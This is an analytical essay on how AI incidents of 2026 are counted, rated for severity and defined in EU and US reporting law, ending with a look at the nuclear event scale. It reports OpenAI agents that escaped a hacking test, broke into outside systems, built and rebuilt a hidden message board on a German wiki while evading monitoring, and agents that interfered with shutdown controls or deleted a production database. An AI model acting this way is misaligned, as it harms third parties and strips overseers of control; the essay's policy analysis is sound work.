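Headlines about the German wiki varied more. Bonifacic (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, called the event a hijacking. On the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, called it an accidental cyberattack. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) used neither "rogue" nor "hijack". All three descriptions are defensible, but only TechSpot's headline gives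 much sense of the stakes, mostly through the word "obscure".

Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that agents had reached at least 12 more websites. Some had also found access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to pull data from an FBI site. Nolan explains in the sixth paragraph that the site exists to publish crime statistics, and in the seventh cites the researchers as saying that the agents did not hack a private FBI database. A count of websites is no better a guide to severity, because it gives the same weight to a school teacher's chemistry wiki, which received about 30 edits from the agents, as to the German wiki, which received 15,000.

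"Rogue" also covers behaviour that involves no intrusion. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, applied the word to a batch of disclosures that included a model inventing earnings figures. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, covered both coding agents that uploaded internal screenshots and a Russian espionage operation in which agents rebuilt malicious software whenever security tools detected it. Uploading the screenshots was an unintended model action, while the espionage was misuse. Prison sentences for careless developers might prevent some unintended actions but would do little to deter espionage.

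### How "tens of thousands" became a toll

In *Scoop*, a September 26 article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total covers any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, which the article mentions in its fourth block of text.

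A total like this depends heavily on how much testing a company does. Mills points out that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large number of incidents. A 5% rate across 400,000 runs, for example, would produce 20,000. A company that doubled its testing would record twice as many incidents without its models getting any worse. If it stopped looking for incidents, it would record none, even if its models still misbehaved.

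Within hours, Marcus (2026) called the number a "toll", a word normally used for the dead and injured, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. He relayed the caveat that most of the incidents had done no known harm, and asked about the rest. That is a fair question, because if only 1% of 20,000 incidents did damage, that would still be 200 harmful events. He then called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. The next day, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) linked the number to new calls for government action. Neither article could have sorted the incidents by severity, because many were not yet public.

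### What the databases count

Public databases do not fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, is broad partly because of the word "incident". In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides, the organisation's director, McGregor (2026), recalls the search for a name in 2018. "Accidents" and "failures" would have left out deliberate harm, "hazards" did not sound like events, and "misuse" and "crashes" were too specific. "Incidents" covered everything, but McGregor now advises people to specify the type, for instance by writing "AI misuse incident" or "AI security incident".

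The 6,173 in his title is the number of reports, and several reports can describe one event. In October 2025 the database held 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Counting each report as an incident would overstate the total more than fourfold.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to submit an event when in doubt, and human editors review each report. This policy suits an archive meant to be complete, but it makes the total a poor measure of danger. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* describes how aviation reserves "accident" for substantial damage or loss of life and uses "incident" when the risk of an accident rises substantially. The database puts both harms and near harms under one heading. In September 2026, its front page, *Welcome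 to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed an AI note-taker that had added false drug use to an Australian patient's record. The same page listed a knife attack that seriously injured three five-year-old boys. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 214 incidents in the database had labels from a scheme that separates harm that has happened from harm that might. MIT's *incident overview*, part of a project that also rates severity, uses a language model to classify the whole database. It classified about half of the incidents as intentionally caused, so a rise in the total could come from criminals, from faulty products or from both. It classified only 2% as happening before a system's release, so the database probably overlaps very little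 with the Axios figure, much of which came from internal testing.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, which processes over 150,000 articles a day, supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the cluster gets the most common label. An event that did real harm could therefore be labeled a hazard if most of the articles were about what might have happened. Another model adds details, including severity, from three articles by prominent outlets, so the severity rating doesn't reflect anything those articles left out.

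The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Software looks for duplicates, but the Medicare breach could still have been counted several times, because its disclosure, the investigation and OpenAI's apology kept it in the news. The labels are also coarse. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a rental-management platform that went down for 30 hours and lost customers' records and reservations. The OECD classes this as an incident because it harmed property and communities, and classes the German wiki as one for much the same reason.

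The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only autonomous agents. When Mawson wrote about it in October 2026, it had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, break-ins, financial transactions and agents that interfered with their shutdown controls. That total is no more reassuring than "tens of thousands", because the two count different things. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live dashboard, has charts by company, agent, technique and point of entry, but lists none by harm.

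*AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used or may have used AI. The paper acknowledges that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. It also grades every attack as confirmed, strong or suspected. The grades measure the evidence that AI was involved, though readers could mistake them for severity levels. A suspected attack can be much more serious than a confirmed one.

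### Counting self-driving car incidents and weighting them

Self-driving cars let us check how far press coverage distorts incident counts. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

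Incident counts based on news can be misleading. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero. But incidents in the database rose slightly over the following months because the suspension attracted so much coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but a count that tracked danger should have fallen.

State collision reports correct for press attention, but a total of them still counts a dented bumper the same as a death. Abraham and colleagues therefore tried applying severity weights to the database's 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The table shows their weights and ratings, and each level's share of the total weight, calculated from them.

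| Severity level | Weight per incident | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The plain count showed essentially no trend (p = 0.78), while the severity-weighted series rose slightly (p = 0.08). The p-value is the probability of a trend at least that strong appearing by chance if there were no real trend, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The correlation between the two series was 0.47, so the months with the most incidents were often not the months with the worst ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be getting more serious without becoming more frequent. That contrast is fragile because the count itself shows a statistically significant rise under a different model in the same paper.

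The researchers also have serious doubts about their severity measure. The ratings come from a field in which analysts judged an incident's importance for national security, which seems to capture political and social impact better than physical injury. No incident has the top rating, even though a Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash in 2016 and an Uber test car killed someone in 2018. The three incidents rated "substantial" are a navigation app's failure during a wildfire, a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The allegations therefore rank above both fatal crashes. Because 96% of the incidents fall in the lowest two levels, the ratings do little to separate them.

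The two crashes whose deaths are missing both happened in the first half of the period, when all 75 incidents together total only 180 points. Rating the crashes "severe" would add nearly 100 points to those early years and would probably turn the apparent rise in severity into a fall.

### A toy example

The number of AI incidents can rise while their total severity falls. Suppose a severity scale has four levels, each ten times worse than the last, so incidents are weighted 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. One year has thirty level-1 incidents and one level-4 incident. The level-4 incident accounts for 1,000 of the total weight of 1,030, or 97%. The next year has sixty level-1 incidents and nothing worse. The count has nearly doubled, from 31 to 60, but the total weight has fallen from 1,030 to 60. A headline saying that AI incidents had almost doubled would be accurate, but readers would not learn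 from it that the year was much less harmful.

The 97% depends on treating each level as ten times worse than the one below it. With the weights that Abraham and colleagues chose, the level-4 event would account for 50 of the 80 points, or 62.5%. The weighted total is also very sensitive to a single rating. If someone mistakenly rated the large event level 3, the first year's total would drop from 1,030 to 130. Publishing the number of events at each level is safer, because readers can then see the thirty smaller events and the large one without accepting anyone's weights.

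### Dismissing every incident at once

Some commentators lump incidents together to play them down. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026) claims that rogue AI does not exist and that all the scary headlines about it are at least misleading. On this view, the systems that broke into important things had been told to hack and merely picked the wrong targets. This reasonably describes the Hugging Face breach, which began with hacking exercises, but it does not fit the Medicare portal incident, where the agent had a health research task, or the wiki incident, where the agents were supposed to be searching the web.

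Gyges takes some dangers seriously, such as government surveillance and the power of AI companies, and is right that alarming stories attract readers. But the essay sorts incidents only into "big" and not big, without explaining what makes one big. It counts one big incident in July and none since. A reader who accepted its argument would have little reason to examine the next incident, and could miss a serious one as easily as an alarmed reader could overrate a trivial one.

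Companies gain when people treat an incident as minor. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowing about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, keeping quiet, and playing the episode down after researchers published it. The evidence includes visits from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents stopped posting. Campaigners gain from large totals, because tens of thousands of incidents make a stronger case for regulation than a handful of serious ones among many harmless ones, and totals grow fastest when almost anything counts as an incident.

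Both sides have an interest, but each has made a valid point. Marcus was right to ask about the incidents that "most" leaves out. As Kobie reports, OpenAI warned that its six disclosures do not show how often its models misbehave, which is true and also suits the company. But neither side has much incentive to supply the missing severity ratings, since a company would have to point out its own worst cases and a campaigner would have to admit that most of the total is minor.

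## What goes wrong when policy uses a single category

Most laws on AI incidents define a single category of event that companies must report by a deadline. Events outside that category carry no duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union (EU) had adopted such reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Three US states have passed laws since. The press tends to count almost any event as an incident, but these laws cover too few. Their thresholds are so high that few of the events of 2026 clearly meet them.

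### How the laws define a reportable incident

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
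- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition is close to the OECD's "serious AI incident" and shares its weakness of leaving many terms vague or undefined. The outcome concerning rights omits the word "serious", so read literally, it would cover a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed a narrower reading. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that under the draft, only large-scale and significant interference with rights is reportable.

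The deadlines depend on the kind of AI. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). For many of these systems, the duties start only in December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that OpenAI and others have signed, that means 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code's other deadlines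 match the 2 and 10 days in the Act.

These deadlines rank events by urgency rather than severity. A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, presumably because an intruder's other targets can still protect themselves. The deadlines also apply only to events that already count as serious.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define it identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. There are four kinds:

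- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

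A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout, in which an AI system escapes its test environment.

Older data breach laws apply whether the attacker is a person or a machine, but they make the victim responsible for reporting. Under European data protection law, an organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning that personal data it holds has been breached. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) adds that operators of essential services must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A regulator can learn from these reports that data leaked from a company like Hugging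 Face, but the rules do not require OpenAI to explain why its agents were there.

The table applies the AI rules to the seven cases as if every rule had been in force at the time. Its entries are interpretations of the definitions, and no regulator has ruled on them.

| Case | EU "serious incident" | Code of Practice deadline, if it qualifies | State "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
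| German wiki | Probably not; harm to property is the only arguable ground | 15 days | No |
| Hugging Face | Disputed | 5 days | Unclear, probably not |
| Australian Medicare portal | Probably not, on the known harm | 5 days | No |
| US visa applications | No | None | No |
| GTG-1002 | Arguable; depends on what the spies took | 5 days | No, unless the damage passed $1 billion |
| Grok images | Plausible, as a large-scale breach of rights | 15 days | No |
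| Intelligence report | No; no harm followed, and the Act exempts national security uses | None | No |

The state definition does not clearly cover any of the seven. GTG-1002 fails the deception test because the law covers only a model that deceives its developer, and in this case people deceived the model.

### Why no breakout clearly meets the US definition

As of the end of November 2026, no breakout had clearly met the states' definition, according to Fischer and Presta. For the Hugging Face breach, three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth kind, deception, applies only if all of its conditions hold at once.

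The models certainly broke rules, but that is different from deceiving someone. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence came in August, when two OpenAI employees described the attack at Black Hat, a security conference. Küsters recounts in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI discovered a message board its agents had set up, reset it and closed the flaws that had allowed it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The rebuilt board is good evidence that the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but weaker evidence of deceit. The published transcripts showed that some agents were open about what they were doing in their written reasoning, and OpenAI's difficulty was finding those passages among millions of records.

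The exception for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI designed its exercise to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena see no sign that OpenAI planned for an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and this event was a long way from mass injury. A regulator could reasonably disagree, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software and attacks a stranger's servers uninstructed is closer to the disasters these laws describe than an ordinary upgrade is. Settling the matter would take an investigation. Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the laws require a company to know whether an event shows increased risk before it has to report the event, although finding that out is the purpose of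 a report. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach in the EU

European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use, and about whether the harm was serious enough.

Küsters thinks the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report applies to models already on it. The model most responsible for the attack was internal. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes a closed test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model used only inside a company may still fall under the Act. OpenAI's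 first disclosure also complicates Küsters's argument, because it named two models and described only one as pre-release.

The harm is just as debatable, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the known damage to property was limited. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but as Fischer and Presta point out, that guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If that is right, whether the next breakout must be reported in Europe could depend on details that have little to do with its danger, such as whether the developer had already put the model on sale.

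According to Euronext, officials said OpenAI told the Commission anyway before going public, as did Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was examining both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By late November, the office was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It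 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

As of December 6, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open this month or slip to January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the record, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The same sources suggest that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That would be a sensible way to avoid the problem of definition, since a company can assess a risk badly whether or not serious harm follows. However, it would still be open to the objection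 that the Act exempts research.

### Too much attention to events that did little harm

A single category can fail in two ways. One is that if the law or the public sets a low threshold for what counts as an incident, trivial events get the treatment meant for grave ones.

OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about the German wiki even though, as The Next Web observes, nobody had shown any measurable harm and neither OpenAI nor the Commission had explained which duty the report fulfilled. Under Hennis's reading of the definition, written before news of the filing, the event met none of the four outcomes. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that reports should be precise about the measures a company intends to take, and that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. The response was mild, but it meant that an office with new powers to fine companies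 was working through a report about spam on a hobbyists' site.

Australia's response to the Medicare breach went much higher, to the prime minister, who later considered the direct effects minor. But much of his complaint was about OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach. A government has good reason to object when a company breaks into its systems and says nothing, so it would be unfair to call the whole response an over-reaction.

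In these cases, events with little known harm took up senior officials' time, but the cases are not evidence that such events have produced bad rules. The more sweeping proposals, such as Marcus's demand for a recall of general-purpose agents, remain proposals.

The staff time required is easier to estimate. In July the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026). If each works 1,600 hours a year, they have about 61,000 hours in total. If companies had to report every episode of misbehaviour, there could be 20,000 reports, on a low reading of the "tens of thousands" in the Axios story. Spending one hour on each would take a third of the new staff's year, and spending three hours would take nearly all of it, leaving them little time to study the Hugging Face breach properly. No regulator is in this position yet, because the current definitions are narrow.

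### Too little attention to grave or cumulative harm

Setting the bar high creates the opposite problem, because serious incidents can go unreported. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that both the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after harm has happened. Under the state laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result. If a hostile government stole the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it to California under that heading until the thief had used the model to injure someone, and the developer might have no way of knowing about the injury.

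Harm that accumulates across incidents is even harder to classify. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the toll of a single incident and has no rule for adding up related ones. At the peak of the Grok episode, the model produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to a figure Gomez and colleagues cite. If each image is an incident, xAI had thousands of minor incidents an hour and none worth reporting. The episode was grave if counted as one incident, but it did not cause the kind of bodily injury or financial loss that the state laws count. The AI Act does better because it covers rights, although it also has no working method for grouping incidents. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* similarly criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for concentrating on one system failing once and neglecting failures that cascade from one AI system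 to another.

Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would be unwell even if they had never used a chatbot. But if ChatGPT made even 1% of them worse, it would harm about 5,000 people without any event for OpenAI to report.

California's thresholds also leave out incidents of moderate severity. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall below both the 50-casualty and billion-dollar thresholds, so it would have the same legal status as the wiki spam.

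The gaps in the incident rules are documented, but it is less certain that they have made governments ignore serious harm. In one prominent counterexample, the European Commission responded to the grave and cumulative harm from Grok's images by opening an investigation of X on January 26, 2026, within weeks of the episode. It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that this law obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission could use it because X is a large platform, and a company offering the same image generator as a small separate app would not have had those duties.

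### Remedies for the wrong cause

Misuse and unintended model actions need different remedies. To stop misuse, a company can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and call the police. To stop its own agents from breaking out, it needs secure test environments, narrow permissions and monitoring that raises an alarm in time. Policymakers who treat all incidents as one problem can easily choose remedies that don't fit the incident.

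The July attack shows this in two ways. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that make its models refuse dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. A law requiring stronger filters in public products would not have prevented the attack. Filters meant to prevent misuse also slowed the response to the attack, which involved no misuse. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial AI services, their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. HSF Kramer recounts that the company had to do the work with a freely downloadable model on its own servers.

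Containment and monitoring failed at OpenAI. According to Küsters, the systems meant to detect such behaviour missed the agents' message board for about two months. OpenAI found it only because the heavy traffic had caused an outage. A better-sealed test environment would not have helped against GTG-1002, because the spies were using a commercially available product. Anthropic closed their accounts, which was the right remedy in that case, but there is no equivalent for an agent that runs on its developer's own computers.

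Criminal law has the same mismatch. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta observe that this fits espionage but leaves no obvious defendant when an agent acts by itself. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also depends on what a person knew and intended. HSF Kramer doubts that the Act's recklessness provision could fill the gap, because it covers recklessness about the damage from an act that somebody meant to commit. The firm expects civil claims to be easier, since a court can consider whether a company took reasonable care over its test without finding that anyone wanted an attack. Nobody has yet tested whether an employer's liability for a rogue employee extends to a rogue agent.

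Some official responses combine different problems. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) presents the enlarged AI Office as a response both to companies that fail to label AI-made content and to companies that fail to control serious cyber risks. One office can do both jobs if it keeps the remedies separate. But labels would have done little to help the women in Grok's pictures, because Grok posted many of the images itself, and everyone who saw those knew an AI had made them.

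The mismatch between particular remedies and particular cases is well documented, but it is harder to show that a single category caused it. The computer crime laws are decades older than the term "AI incident", and legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind.

### Reasons to keep quiet

If a report of spam carries the same label as a report of a death, a company has a reason to avoid filing either. This is the least well supported of the four effects.

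Late disclosure is easy to document. OpenAI delayed disclosing the Medicare breach. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks before Reuters published the story. But fear of a label is only one possible motive for delay. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its internal investigation of the Australian case first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It was also dealing with a much larger breach at the time of the wiki disclosure.

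The better argument is Arnold and Llerena's warning that, while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. The EU inquiry fits this warning fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early and supplied documents, and they are the two companies that now expect formal investigations. Press accounts of the planned investigations do not mention Google, whose model also broke into three companies. The Commission may have sound reasons for the difference, such as what the breaches did or where the victims were, but the outcome could still lead company lawyers to advise disclosing less next time.

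The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That may help in court, but it cannot do much about bad press. Responsible companies also have to worry about other companies' incidents. McGregor, the AI Incident Database's director, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. The experiments on how people generalise from one algorithm to others suggest that this fear is realistic.

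However, companies disclosed a great deal in 2026, when events of every severity were being called incidents. OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack and let outside investigators in, Anthropic published an assessment of its own breakouts, and OpenAI sent the Commission a report on a wiki, which it probably had no duty to send. Publicity forced some of these disclosures, but if a single label strongly deterred companies from disclosing, there should have been fewer of them.

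### The case for one broad category

A single category that covered far more events than today's laws do would have advantages. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a well-developed version based on the rules for US nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a user with no security training find and exploit flaws in real software. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

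Ortega's rule is simpler than current law because the developer would not need to decide whether harm to property was "serious" or whether a catastrophic risk had "materially" increased. It is also precautionary, like the nuclear, aviation and biological safety rules that treat near misses or early warning signs as incidents. An agency would hear that a protection had failed before anyone was hurt. A broad rule should also be harder to game, because companies that rate their own incidents will be tempted to rate them low, and this rule would not require a rating.

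This last advantage is limited because the developer also writes the claims. A cautious legal department would make few claims and keep them vague, so hardly any event could weaken one. The agency would need to set minimum standards for the document. Arnold and Llerena see the same risk in any rule that ties reporting to a company's own risk assessment, since a company could respond by assessing less.

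Ortega's category is also narrower than it first appears. It covers only threats to national security, so the Grok images would fall outside it. It applies only to models that the public can use, which would exclude the internal model behind most of the July attack, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such a case for internal models too. GTG-1002 would almost certainly qualify, because a state's successful use of Claude for espionage weakens any claim that Claude gives such attackers little help. The wiki is a borderline case that would depend on whether OpenAI had claimed that its agents could only read the web.

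### The case for narrow duties

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposing case to Bloomberg Government in December 2025. He argued that overly broad reporting rules burden both the companies that build AI and those that use it, and collect information that nobody needs. He said disclosure laws are usually well intentioned but can still fail to produce anything useful. He would focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to become law.

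The worry about useless information has become more persuasive since then. A regulator that received a report of every episode in the Axios total would mostly read about events that did no known harm. Reporting would also be harder for a small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model, which may have nobody to spare, than for a large laboratory that can hire people to file reports.

Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, disagrees with Thierer about lawsuits. She argues that a company in court has to show it acted reasonably, and that a record of reporting incidents and learning from them is evidence that it did. This is true if the company fixed the problem, but if it reported a flaw and then did nothing, the same record would prove that it knew about the flaw. Thierer is therefore right that reporting creates legal risk,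 though much of that risk falls on companies that arguably deserve it.

The events of 2026 count against narrow reporting duties like California's. SB 53 is about as narrow as a reporting law can be, and it did not clearly require a report of the year's best-known AI incident. This does not quite refute Thierer, because he spoke of specific capabilities and SB 53 depends mostly on the number of deaths. A rule requiring developers to report any case in which their model broke into an outsider's computer without instructions would be narrow and easy to apply. It would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and the Anthropic and Google break-ins, while leaving out most of the test failures. But legislators would have to anticipate the dangerous capability, and few in 2025 would have thought of agents building a message board.

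Ortega and Thierer are partly arguing about different questions. Ortega is most persuasive about what a government should hear about, and Thierer about how much work a company should have to do. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but make reports of near misses voluntary. OpenAI could then have chosen whether to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena propose a better division. They would require short, simple reports on a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that harmed nobody, and use narrow definitions only for heavier obligations. Companies could combine minor events into periodic reports, and only the worst would need an immediate response. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have covered the wiki in a few lines of a quarterly summary and given investigators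 a full account of the Hugging Face breach. The law would need written criteria to distinguish these kinds of events, and a single category doesn't provide them.

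## What severity scales in other fields got right and wrong

Other fields have written severity criteria, in one case more than 50 years ago. The hazards are too different for AI regulators to copy any of them outright, but most of the scales' faults came from choices that anyone designing a severity scale has to make about what to measure, where to draw the lines and what to call each level. Nuclear and aviation officials use their scales to classify events that have already happened, while asteroid, hurricane and terrorism ratings are warnings about something that might happen.

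### How the nuclear event scale works

When several nuclear accidents attracted worldwide attention in the 1980s, governments had no common way to describe how bad each one was. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together experts to create one, the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the rules. Officials in each country rate their own events from 0 to 7, and the designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents".

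The table gives an example for each level. Releases are measured in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, with every substance converted to the equivalent amount of radioactive iodine.

| Level | Name | Approximate release to the air | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion of a Soviet nuclear waste tank, 1957 |
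| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | Not used | A worker with severe radiation burns to one hand |
| 2 | Incident | Not used | A hospital electrician exposed to a treatment beam, without symptoms |
| 1 | Anomaly | Not used | One member of the public exposed above the annual legal limit |
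| 0 | Below scale | Not used | An event with no safety significance |

Officials rate an event on three criteria: its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a large plant, and "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to prevent an accident. The event gets the highest level it reaches on any of the three.

For small events, the rating for effects on people depends on the dose and how many people received it. If a member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts, the event is at least Level 2. The minimum rises to Level 3 if ten people do and Level 4 if a hundred do. For large accidents, officials use the amount of radioactive material released, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when a reactor has failed badly. If they used doses, a country with good emergency services would get a milder rating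 for the same failure.

The barriers criterion covers events such as a reactor core melting while the surrounding building holds the radioactive material in. Three Mile Island could therefore reach Level 5 even though it killed nobody.

The safeguards criterion exists because most nuclear safety events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt no one. According to the manual, if only actual consequences counted, all of these would be Level 0, and a trivial fault would get the same rating as an alarming one. At most facilities, officials therefore ask how bad the consequences would have been if every safeguard had failed, and how many independent safeguards were still working. At a running reactor, they consider whether anything happened that required the weakened safeguards to work and, if not, how likely that was. They can add a level if a single cause disabled several safeguards,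 if procedures were inadequate, or if the event revealed a poor safety culture.

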